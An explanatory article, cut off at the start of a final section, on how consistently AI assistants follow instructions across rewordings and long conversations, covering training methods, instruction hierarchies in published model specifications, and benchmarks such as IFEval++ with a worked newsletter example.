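# Consistent instruction-following in AI assistants, across kinds of instruction and over long conversations

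## What consistent instruction-following means

An AI assistant is a large language model, a program that predicts text, which a developer has trained further to answer messages and carry out requests. Instruction-following is its ability to produce replies that meet the terms of a request, including any limits on length, format, tone or content. The ability is consistent when it does not depend on incidental details, such as which of several equivalent wordings the user chose or how long the conversation has run. Assistants are often inconsistent. A model may keep to a word limit phrased one way but exceed the same limit phrased another way, or, when told not to use bullet points, avoid them for three replies and use them in the fourth.

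### How a chat becomes one text

A language model receives a conversation as a single text, even though the chat window shows separate messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running language models, explains that all such models, chat-trained or not, simply continue a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Software uses a template to turn the messages into that sequence, adding markers that show each message's role. The common roles are user, assistant and system; system messages contain directives on how the model should act. System text usually comes first, in an opening called the system prompt, where the company deploying the assistant can set rules for the whole conversation. After the latest user message, many templates add a marker that opens an assistant message, which the model then writes. Without this marker, a model may continue the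 user's message instead of answering it.

Models learn these markers in training, and different models use different markers, even when they share a base model. Hugging Face compares two such assistants, both built on Mistral-7B, and warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. If a model seems to ignore its system prompt, it is therefore worth checking first whether the template is wrong.

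A model's context is all the text it reads before it writes a reply. The model itself carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation with every request. (A feature now in beta stores the conversation for a few minutes so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier messages are still part of the context.) A rule the user gave in the first message therefore persists only as text in the context, and it gets further from the end with each exchange.

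The assistant's earlier replies also become part of its input. If the user has banned bullet points but the fourth reply contains some, the model's context for the fifth includes both the ban and an example of an assistant breaking it. According to Anthropic's guide, the earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, since developers can write them. A tester can therefore place a model at the thirtieth turn of an invented conversation, where a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply.

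### How training produces an assistant

A model first learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably follow requests. Developers then train it further in stages. Two openly documented recipes, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, use supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

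Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, and training adjusts the model so that each token of the response becomes more probable given the text before it. The model learns formats, types of task and patterns of conversation from these examples. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixing It in Post* that when several responses are plausible, imitation does not ensure that the model gives the one people would prefer.

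Training on human preferences addresses that gap by having people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, which *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) describes, a second model learns from these choices to score replies. Its loss for one comparison is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are its scores for the preferred and rejected replies and σ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as r⁺ rises further above r⁻. The assistant is then trained to maximise its score minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization skips the scoring model and trains the assistant on the pairs. The preferences need not come from humans. For many of its pairs, the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) took the preferred reply from a large model and the rejected one from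 a small model. Preferred replies tended to be longer, so a model trained on them grows wordier, which is a problem for users who set word limits. To counter this, *Olmo 3* capped the length difference at 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn pairs.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In the classic preference method, the learned scorer supplies the reward. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that a newer variant replaces that scorer with a fixed rule. The variant's training data includes prompts with constraints, which are requirements on a reply that a short program can check, such as "under 100 words". The approach works, though unevenly. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model's score from 82.0 to 85.8 on IFEval, a test of such constraints that the developers consulted during development. The model's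 score rose from 29.3 to 32.3 on IFBench, a similar test that they kept unseen. The choice of reward also matters. When the developers trained a related model on IFEval-style prompts alone, its general chat quality fell as its IFEval score rose.

The format of training examples may matter as much as the training method. Djuhera and colleagues labelled two large public fine-tuning sets. In the Tülu 3 set, 95.5% of examples consist of one user message and one reply. Longer conversations make up 23% of its editing examples but only 0.5% of its mathematics examples. In the other set, SmolTalk, only 30% of examples are labelled single-turn. This somewhat understates the single-turn share, because the labels are based on the number of individual messages, and another 28% of examples have only three messages, enough for one complete turn. Preference data also leans toward single-turn examples. Of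 the 259,922 prompts in the Olmo 3 Instruct preference mix, 10,000, or just under 4%, come from its two dedicated multi-turn sets.

Less has been documented about how many examples are fully specified, with everything the reply needs stated at the outset. The closest figure comes from Djuhera and colleagues, who used a language model to rate the clarity and specificity of user inputs. It rated more than 80% of the inputs in both sets good or excellent. This figure is only a rough guide, because a clear prompt can still omit something important and a different judge model rated far more inputs excellent. It does suggest that these models train mostly on requests that are complete and clear from the start, while real users often add details as they go, and performance drops when a request comes in pieces. These findings don't directly describe the leading commercial assistants, whose training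 data is mostly private.

### A newsletter, and three demands

Suppose a user is drafting a monthly newsletter for a community garden. In her first message she asks for an introduction and says that every piece should be under 150 words, have no bullet points and use a warm tone. These are standing instructions, meant to hold until she changes or withdraws them. A program can check the word count and the absence of bullet points, but the request for a warm tone is a semantic instruction, one about meaning or manner, and checking it takes a reader's judgement. Over the next ten turns she asks for a planting calendar, a thank-you note to volunteers and a notice about the water bill. At turn 12 she writes that pieces can run to 250 words from now on. The conversation continues to turn 30.

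Consistent instruction-following partly means behaving the same way when the same request is worded differently. "Keep it under 150 words", "150 words is the ceiling" and "please don't go over 150 words" mean the same thing, so the user's choice of wording should not affect whether the assistant keeps to the limit. The assistant also has to follow the instruction, because exceeding the limit under all three wordings would be consistent but useless.

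She also needs the assistant to follow different kinds of instruction equally well. An assistant might respect every wording of the word limit and still be unable to keep a warm tone, or to lay out the planting calendar as a table when asked. Rephrasing would not reveal this weakness, because the assistant fails the instruction however she words it. The gap between Olmo 3's scores on IFEval and IFBench suggests that skill with one set of checkable constraints is weak evidence of skill with another. Some instructions are harder than others, so exact equality is too much to expect, but a large gap leaves the user guessing which of her instructions the assistant will follow.

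Consistent instruction-following also requires the same behaviour at turn 30 as at turn 1. A ban on bullet points should apply to the last item of a newsletter as well as the first. Success on short requests does not show that a model will manage this. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's reply to a standalone request with its reply to the same request at the end of a conversation of up to eight user messages. The request was always self-contained, so the model never needed information from earlier turns. A judge model chose the better reply, and a score of 50% would mean that the conversation made no difference. GPT-5 Chat's in-conversation replies won 40.2% of the time, GPT-5.2's 47.6% and Olmo 3.1 32B's 34.0%, while Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation, at 53.2%. The test measures the general quality of a reply, not whether it keeps a standing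 rule, but it shows that the presence of earlier turns can be enough to make a model handle a request less well.

Consistent instruction-following means that an assistant's replies should all meet the instructions, though their wording may differ. Assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so the same context can yield one introduction that opens with the weather and another that opens with the tomatoes. If both are warm, free of bullet points and under 150 words, as instructed, the difference is not a failure, because the user has lost nothing.

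An assistant can change course when the user does and still be consistent. After turn 12, the 150-word limit is a superseded instruction, one that the user has replaced, and it would be a mistake to keep enforcing it. The active instructions, those in force at a given turn, are now a limit of 250 words, no bullet points and a warm tone. It would also be a mistake to drop the other two rules because the limit changed. Each reply should therefore be judged by the instructions active at the time, so a 220-word piece would exceed the limit at turn 1 but not at turn 30.

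### Early findings

The first studies of instruction-tuned models (models fine-tuned on many tasks, each with a written instruction) found that the form of an instruction mattered. In their survey, Lou and colleagues combined two results into the rule that models tuned on short instructions do badly on long ones, and vice versa.

The evidence for the first half is an experiment by Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They tuned one version of their model on natural sentences, such as a polite request to translate a line into French, and another on labels that gave only the names of the task and dataset. The second version did substantially worse on types of task absent from training. This is weaker evidence than the survey's rule suggests, because the experiment tested whether training needs instructions at all, and a bracketed dataset name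 is not really a short instruction.

In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested the reverse direction more directly. They took models tuned on paragraph-length task definitions, of the kind written for human annotators, and gave them new tasks with brief prompts. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did poorly. The team also altered the long definitions. On a textual entailment task (judging whether one statement follows from another), repeating a sentence barely changed accuracy, from 40.1 to 41.3, but deleting common function words cut it to 31.6 and scrambling the word order to 8.6.

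Two worked examples in the prompt removed most of this sensitivity to wording, partly because the models relied more on the examples than on the instruction. On questions about whether a passage contains an answer, models scored 53.3 when given the examples with the definition of a randomly chosen task, and 49.8 when given the correct definition without examples. A model that makes so little use of the instruction can be consistent across wordings and still do badly with a requirement like the gardener's word limit.

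Lou and colleagues concluded that tuned models are robust to small edits to an instruction but not to large ones, and recommended training on several wordings of each task. Their survey also reports that paraphrasing an instruction can change performance hugely, which is not quite consistent with that conclusion. This may be partly because "robust" sometimes means better than an untuned model and sometimes means good enough to rely on.

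*Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) measured the comparative sense directly by testing ten instruction-tuned versions of the LLaMA 7B model against the original. On a multiple-choice knowledge test given with three different instructions, the original's accuracy varied by 1.6 percentage points between its best and worst instruction, while the tuned versions' accuracy varied by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The gains were less uniform on a second test, which measured how often a model gave the same answer to paraphrases of the same factual query. The original did so 81.9% of the time and the tuned versions between 80.5% and 84.8%. Only six of the ten improved by more than the 1.4 points that the researchers treated as significant.

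Fierro and colleagues also tested classification tasks in which the input was either paraphrased or negated. A consistent model should generally keep its answer when the input is paraphrased and change it when the input is negated. The original model scored 84.7 for consistency under paraphrase but 42.3 under negation, and the best tuned version reached only 51.9 under negation. Tuning made the models steadier but left them poor at detecting when a small change in wording changed the meaning. The questions were all short and self-contained, the models were small by today's standards, and none of the tests required a model to keep following a rule across a conversation.

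## Deciding which instructions are in force

Before testing whether an assistant follows its instructions, a tester has to decide which instructions are in force at each point in the conversation. For a single request, this is usually obvious. By turn 12 of a long conversation, the user may have set several rules, changed one, and made a passing remark that might have been another. The tester should write down which instructions apply at each turn before anyone reads the model's replies. If two graders decide this as they go, they may score the same reply differently, and their disagreement will look like inconsistency in the model. A grader who has already seen a reply may also favor whichever interpretation makes it correct.

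Written answers need checking too. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built test conversations in which a simulated user revises a task, and recorded the intended final task for each. When they audited the 125 test cases, they could recover that task in 95% of them. In the other six or so, a model might fail without misreading anything. A simple safeguard is to have a second person read each conversation and list the active instructions without seeing the first person's list.

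Two AI companies have published documents that answer part of this question for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists largely of direct instructions to the model, including a procedure for choosing among conflicting requests. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They acknowledge that relying on judgement makes behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. Evaluation is harder partly because two testers who would usually agree when applying "the later message wins" may disagree when looking for the most plausible interpretation.

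OpenAI replaced its 2025 Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the system for ranking instructions "fundamentally unchanged". The 2025 procedure is therefore probably still a good guide, though details may differ. Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI still warns that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade publication KIberblick.

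### How long an instruction lasts

An instruction may cover one reply or all later ones, and users often don't say which. Phrases like "from now on" and "every piece" signal a standing instruction, while "for this one" limits it to a single reply. Without such a phrase, the assistant usually has to infer the scope from the content. If a user asks for a planting calendar as a table and then for a thank-you note to volunteers, few people would expect the note to be a table too.

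A product can also have its own rule for how long an instruction stays in force. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a June 2025 update to voice conversations, after which the assistant, when asked to translate, keeps translating throughout the conversation until the user tells it to stop or switch. A tester can turn documented behavior like this directly into a test.

Under OpenAI's 2025 procedure, an instruction lapses when a later message from the same level of authority contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, for example by changing the subject. When it's hard to tell a new subject from a follow-up question, the assistant should lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant, using common-sense cues such as how much time has passed between messages. Under this default, the gardener's ban on bullet points would still apply when she moves from the planting calendar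 to the water bill, since both are newsletter pieces. It's less clear whether the ban would cover a packing list for her holiday in the same chat.

Some preferences apply even though nobody has stated them. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect implicit standards that a user might not think to mention, such as staying in the programming language the user is already working in. A tester can't list all of these in advance, so it seems best to score the stated instructions and record violations of unstated ones separately. That way, disagreements about unstated standards don't affect the main result.

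Memory features raise the same problem across conversations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version of the Model Spec has a subsection on how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. If the gardener banned bullet points in a chat last month, the ban is evidence of her taste, but a request for bullet points today should override it. Testers can avoid the issue by turning memory off, or they can include the stored memories in the written answer.

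An instruction can also be in force when the model can no longer see it. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations, prioritizing the newest and most relevant text, and that users may not know what was cut. If the software drops the message in which the gardener banned bullet points, her ban still applies, and a reply with bullet points breaks it. But the tester should record whether the ban was in the context, because the right fix depends on whether the model could see the rule it broke.

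### Whether a new instruction replaces an old one

If two instructions from the same person can't both be met, the later one prevails; otherwise, both normally apply. The hard cases mostly involve semantic instructions. "Under 250 words" clearly replaces "under 150 words", but a request for a formal notice may or may not cancel an earlier request for a warm tone, since a notice can be both. OpenAI's rule covers what to do about a contradiction, but the reader still has to decide whether there is one.

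A new instruction, like the gardener's higher word limit, should replace no more of the earlier instructions than it needs to. Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Their example of a too-liberal reading is making substantive changes to an essay's content when the user asked for help with its flow.

The assistant's own replies have no authority in OpenAI's scheme. If a user bans bullet points and the assistant uses them in its fourth reply, the ban still applies to the fifth, even if the user didn't complain. A human assistant might eventually take the user's silence as acceptance, which isn't an absurd inference. But the stricter rule is better for a test, because otherwise a model could cancel an instruction by breaking it often enough.

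Users can also override defaults, which are behaviours the developer has chosen for when nobody has given an instruction. In the 2025 version, only an explicit request can override some defaults, while context can override others, called guidelines. For example, a user who wants the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. KIberblick reports that the October 2026 revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style, and that OpenAI now wants style to depend more on users' preferences. Testers now have fewer published defaults for scoring formatting that the user never mentioned.

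### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Suppose the company that runs the newsletter tool has written "never use emoji" in its system prompt, and the gardener asks for a few in the thank-you note. The two instructions come from different people, so recency doesn't determine which one applies. In 2024, OpenAI introduced an approach that ranks instructions by source. The model learns in training which message roles outrank others, and no separate program enforces the ranking.

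The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from the Model Spec itself, and no message can override them. OpenAI reserves system messages for itself, so a deploying company's system prompt counts as a developer message. Quoted text, tool results and the assistant's earlier replies normally have no authority.

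To decide which instructions apply, the model should gather every instruction that might be relevant and assign each the authority level of its source. It should then discard any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level supersedes, and any that seem to be mistakes. The remaining instructions are in force. The gardener can overrule her own earlier messages, but even her latest message can't overrule the company's ban on emoji.

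The written answer also has to cover what the assistant should tell her. Under the 2025 procedure, the model should typically ignore an instruction that doesn't apply, but it should be open about one that is beyond its abilities. A thank-you note that omits the emoji without comment would therefore be acceptable. The gardener might well disagree, because to her the assistant has simply failed to do as she asked. Users often can't see the system prompt, so a model that is consistent by the company's standard can look erratic to them.

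OpenAI defends the ranking partly on grounds of control. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously, so models should follow the chain of command. The 2025 version of the spec gives developers wide latitude, on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. Competition does little to protect users who can't easily switch.

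Anthropic's approach is less mechanical. Askell and colleagues use the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, including operators (companies or individuals building on Anthropic's platform) and users. *Claude's new constitution* describes guidance on how Claude should help Anthropic, operators and users, when helping one may conflict with helping another. Claude should respect an operator's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, and a user's right to make decisions within their own life and purview. A ban on emoji looks like a product decision, so Claude should probably follow it. The right answer would be harder to predict if the operator had banned something that mattered more to the user.

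A model's overall score for following OpenAI's Model Spec may be a poor measure of how well it respects the ranking of instruction sources. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a suite of tests of how well models follow the Spec, which also covers honesty, risky topics and style. A model could therefore score better overall without getting better at handling a conflict between developer and user. Tests of the ranking itself have mostly used one instruction from a higher source and one from a lower source, which either agree or conflict. A model that does well on these tests may still struggle when rules from three or four sources interact.

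A single compliance score also doesn't show why a model failed. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) separates three causes in models that reason before they answer. If a reply to the gardener contains emoji, the model may have overlooked the ban, noticed both instructions but wrongly decided that hers prevailed, or concluded in its reasoning that the ban applied and then used emoji anyway. In the last case, more training on how to rank sources probably wouldn't help, because the model already ranks them correctly.

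### When to ask

Sometimes the rules don't settle what the user wants, and the assistant has to guess or ask. Asking uses up a turn, but a wrong guess gives the user a reply she can't use. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wanted the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In the new version, according to Mowshowitz, the model should cover all the plausible readings in one reply if it can, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Anthropic's guidance is to look for the most plausible interpretation. It gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy", and who may be better served by several words than by exactly one.

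A workable threshold for testers is that the assistant should ask for clarification when the possible readings call for different replies, no single reply would satisfy all of them, and a wrong guess would do more harm than the delay. A guess is usually fine for a paragraph that the gardener will read before using, but the assistant should ask before emailing 300 members.

The scoring also has to allow for models that ask questions. Zhang and colleagues give zero when the model produces nothing their grader can score, which presumably includes a final reply that only asks a question. That is reasonable when the conversation determines the task, as theirs are meant to. At an ambiguous turn, though, a model would lose points for sensibly asking what the user meant, so the simulated user should have an answer ready.

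### Keeping a record of active instructions

Recent research offers a simple way to record these decisions. Zhang and colleagues treat what the user currently wants as a set of separate goals, G, which each edit changes in one of three ways:

- Add(g): Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ ∪ {g}
- Delete(g): Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ \ {g}
- Replace(g, g′): Gₜ₊₁ = (Gₜ \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

Here t counts the edits, ∪ {g} adds a goal to the set and \ {g} removes one. The reply should be graded against the instructions in the set after the last edit. The paper also notes that another benchmark, EvolIF, adds, deletes and modifies constraints in a similar way.

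Each entry should be small enough to change independently. "Warm and under 150 words" makes two entries, because the user may later change one and keep the other. If the gardener later writes that 150 words is the ceiling, the set stays the same, because this only rewords an existing instruction.

A plain set doesn't record how long an instruction lasts or who gave it, so a tester has to add both. The tester can record an instruction for one reply as an Add, then a Delete as soon as the reply is finished. The system prompt can have its own set, which takes precedence where the two sets conflict. The table below shows six turns from the newsletter conversation. It omits the company's ban on emoji, which stays in force throughout.

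| Turn | What the gardener asks | Edit | Her instructions in force for this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An introduction; every piece under 150 words, no bullet points, warm | Add three entries | under 150 words, no bullet points, warm |
| 3 | The planting calendar, as a table | Add "table", for this reply only | under 150 words, no bullet points, warm, table |
| 5 | A thank-you note; every piece from now on to end with the committee's name | Add "sign-off" | under 150 words, no bullet points, warm, sign-off |
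| 8 | A notice about the unpaid water bill, which should sound firm | Disputed, for this reply only | under 150 words, no bullet points, sign-off, firm, and perhaps warm |
| 10 | A reminder about the next work day; no more sign-offs | Delete "sign-off" | under 150 words, no bullet points, warm |
| 12 | Pieces can run to 250 words from now on | Replace the word limit | under 250 words, no bullet points, warm |

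Turn 8 is the one reasonable people would disagree about. One reader will say that "firm" replaces "warm" for this notice, because the gardener is chasing money and wants members to take her seriously. Another will say the notice should be firm but friendly, because she asked for warmth in every piece and never withdrew that request. A curt notice would pass only on the first reading, but one that sets a clear deadline and thanks members for their help could pass on both, and a good assistant would probably write that one without asking. The tester should mark "warm" as disputed at this turn and leave it out of the main score, but still grade the undisputed entries. "Warm" clearly applies again at turn 10, because the request for firmness concerned only the notice, so a tester who recorded turn 8 as a permanent Replace would get every later turn wrong.

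A model that missed the change at turn 12 and kept to 150 words would still pass the test, because a 140-word piece is also under 250 words. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in tests where the simulated user later withdraws a requirement. They keep such a requirement only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. To find out whether the model noticed the new limit, the tester would need to request something the old limit rules out, such as a piece of at least 200 words.

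Removing an instruction may not remove its effects. Suppose the assistant limited the planting calendar to six crops to stay under 150 words. Once the limit rises, the reason for choosing six is gone, but the short list is still in the conversation and may shape the next version. Zhang and colleagues warn about such leftover conclusions and find that models do much worse when they must work out the final task from a series of edits than when they receive it directly. The record should therefore note which earlier choices depended on an instruction, where the conversation makes that clear.

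The method suits requests that break into separate parts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. "Make it sound like last spring's issue" is hard to split because it covers tone, length, layout and perhaps jokes. A tester can keep it as one entry and ask a reader to judge the result, but if the user later asks for fewer jokes, only part of the entry changes, and someone has to decide what still applies.

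## Testing the same request in different wordings

Once the active instructions are written down, a tester can check whether the assistant follows them however the user words a request. The tester writes several variants of each request, confirms that each is still a request for what the grader will score, runs them all, and reports the share of requests for which every variant passes.

An average pass rate doesn't show how many requests pass in every wording. Suppose a tester runs 40 newsletter requests in ten wordings each, and 380 of the 400 replies pass, an average of 95%. If all 20 failures fall on two requests, the assistant handles the other 38 in all ten wordings. If they fall on 20 different requests, half of the requests have a wording that fails, and a user can't know in advance which wording to avoid.

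Checking that the variants ask for the same thing takes more care than writing them. For example, a reply of exactly 150 words breaks "keep it under 150 words" but satisfies "150 words is the ceiling", though the user means the same thing by both. A program that applied the first rule to both would fail some correct replies, and the tester would blame the model for a fault in the test. In this case, the tester can easily fix the problem by accepting 150 words under every wording.

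### How IFEval++ makes its variants

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, applied this procedure to IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain 25 types of constraint. In a pilot experiment on 48 prompts that set a word count, they changed only the number, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, and the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around"). With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though any reply that meets the first limit also meets the second.

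The full benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 test cases, each with an original prompt and nine variants, three of each of three types. One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. The first type of variant rephrases the prompt, for example by asking for a "blog-style article" with the same 400-word minimum. The second type keeps the original text and adds a harmless constraint, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs, but the grader scores only the original requirement. The third type changes a value, for example to "around 450 words", and the grader's settings change to match. Some constraints, such as a reply in JSON format, have no value to change, so the variant sets a different task under the same constraint.

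Since a language model wrote the variants, some were bound to be faulty. The team built a validity checker that gives another model (GPT-5-mini) the prompt, the grader's settings and the grading code. The checker rejects a variant unless the prompt states everything the code will check, its format allows a passing reply, and nothing else in it contradicts the scored constraints. To measure how many faults the checker missed, the team planted errors in test cases. The checker caught 898 of 900 while the team was refining it and 2,997 of 3,000 afterwards. Planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, so the true miss rate could be higher.

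Human-written tests need the same scrutiny. Dong and colleagues found an IFEval prompt that required the letter "o" at least six times, while the grader accepted only fewer than six. Another prompt required the model both to repeat a passage containing commas and to use no commas. The team corrected such cases before testing any models.

### What the variants revealed

The team's metric, reliable@k, is the share of test cases in which a model passes all k variants of a prompt (counting the original as one of the k). For a single case with replies y₁ to yₖ:

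reliable@k = 1 if y₁, y₂, …, yₖ all pass, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark score is the average over all cases. When k is 1, this is ordinary accuracy.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, the newest from September 2025. By default, each model chose its most probable token at every step, so chance had little effect on the comparison. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on reliable@10, a relative fall of 18.3%, which was the smallest of any model. The largest was 61.8%, for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows the fall by type of variant for four models. In each middle column, a case succeeds only if the original prompt and its three variants of that type all pass.

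| Model | Original prompt only | With three rephrasings | With three added constraints | With three changed values or tasks | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

The headline drops in score therefore overstate the effect of wording. The rephrasings alone are the right test of whether phrasing matters, and three of them lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points and that of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by 3.2. The other variants lowered scores more, partly because they are harder. An added constraint gives the model more to plan for, and the team's instructions for changing values were to make the new ones typically more challenging.

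Even then, scores are comparable only at the same k, because each new variant is another chance to fail. When the team used only rephrasings, scores kept falling until k reached about 16. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini scored similarly at small k, but GPT-4.1-mini scored higher at larger k.

A high score on the original prompts doesn't guarantee a high score on the variants. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10. The exact ranks mean little, because with 541 cases the sampling error on a score near 60% is about four points either way. But a buyer who chose by IFEval score would have seen Gemma trail two models by seven points, when it trailed them by no more than two on reliable@10.

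The system prompt also affected the results. Some system prompts with instructions to adapt to a particular kind of user lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. A system prompt describing the model as highly skilled at following instructions brought no improvement. So it makes sense to test an assistant with the system prompt it will have in deployment.

Running ten prompts per case takes ten times as much compute as running one, so it would help to predict which prompts will fail. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence that it would follow each prompt, then measured how well the ratings separated successes from failures on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings scored 0.549, barely better than chance. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations scored 0.757, but the team still judged it far from reliable.

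### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

An assistant that chooses its words partly at random can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time, even if the wording stays the same. The metric pass^k measures this by running the same prompt k times and counting a success only if every run passes, whereas reliable@k uses k different prompts.

Dong and colleagues ran each IFEval prompt ten times with random sampling. Llama 3.3 70B scored 92.1 on single prompts, 85.6 on ten repeats and 71.0 on ten variants. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 73.0, 53.0 and 34.8. Repeating a prompt therefore misses many of the failures that variants expose.

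The 14.6 points between Llama's last two scores can't all be attributed to wording, because the variants include harder tasks. The team also ran them without random sampling, whereas most deployed assistants do sample, so their users face failures from both wording and chance. To separate the two, a tester could run several rephrasings of each request, several times each. If one rephrasing fails every time and the others pass, the wording is probably at fault, but if all of them fail occasionally, chance is the more likely cause.

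Failures on IFEval++ also cluster on certain cases. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in about 66% of cases (0.959¹⁰). It actually does so in about 78%. The 95.9% is its IFEval score, and its true pass rate across the variants is probably lower because many of them are harder. Using a lower rate would reduce the 66% and make the clustering look stronger. The gap is larger in weak models. At 58% per prompt, Qwen3-0.6B would be expected to pass all ten in fewer than 1% of cases, but it does so in 22%.

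Clustering helps testers because some requests are safe in almost any wording, and a test can identify the limited set that isn't. The type of constraint explains part of the pattern. Across six strong models, average accuracy on prompts that required a title was 99.1%, and reliable@10 was still 96.0%. For replies entirely in capital letters, the figures were 79.7% and 38.7%. On word counts, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% accuracy to 88.0% reliable@10, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%, so the gardener's limit would be much safer with GPT-5. Training on varied wordings can reduce such failures, as can sampling several replies and keeping one that passes a check.

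### Stable averages, changing answers

Wording also matters for factual and mathematical questions, though the average score can hide its effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions, from GPT-3.5 and small open models to GPT-4.1. The questions came from two factual tests, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. As in IFEval++, the models answered without random sampling.

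Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points between the original wordings and the paraphrases, and never by more than 7.3. But for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across all the wordings.

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, as Qwen3-1.7B's results on TruthfulQA show. The model answered 16.9% of the original questions correctly, and its majority verdict was also correct for 16.9%, yet the verdict changed for 23.1% of questions. The flip rates that Faghih and colleagues report imply that about 5.7% of questions went from correct to not correct and about 5.7% went the other way, which left the average unchanged. The remaining changes, about half of the total, were between a wrong answer and no answer. Similarly, the early finding that instruction-tuned models' accuracy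 varies little from one instruction to another does not show that their individual answers stay the same.

Models score much lower when they must answer a question correctly in every wording, as they do on IFEval++. GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original GSM8K questions correctly, but only 70.0% correctly in every wording. Larger Qwen 3 models were generally more consistent, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning first. Turning on reasoning raised the share of MATH-500 questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in every wording from 76.7% to 93.6%.

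These strict scores depend heavily on the quality of the paraphrases, because one bad paraphrase can fail a whole set. Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, then used a language model to check that the meaning was the same and a second program to check that each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the result for 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset. GSM8K had the lowest agreement, 92.4%, and an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question. If the other 7.6% of paraphrases did change the question and were spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty version. Not every change of meaning alters the answer, but GPT-4.1's score of 70.0% may still be too low.

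The team addressed this by repeating the GSM8K analysis with only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. Agreement with human annotators rose to about 97.7%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the original and majority verdicts differ, fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. Faulty paraphrases thus seem to explain some but not all of the instability in a strong model. The stricter filter made little difference for weaker models such as Llama 3 8B, whose rate fell from 13.7% to 13.1%.

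*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that a single wording was rarely best or worst across all examples. In tests of four models, the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability on average, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A phrasing of the word limit that works for the planting calendar may therefore fail for the water bill. A company can standardise the wording in its system prompt, but it should still test that wording on many different requests.

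### Whether the scoring is to blame

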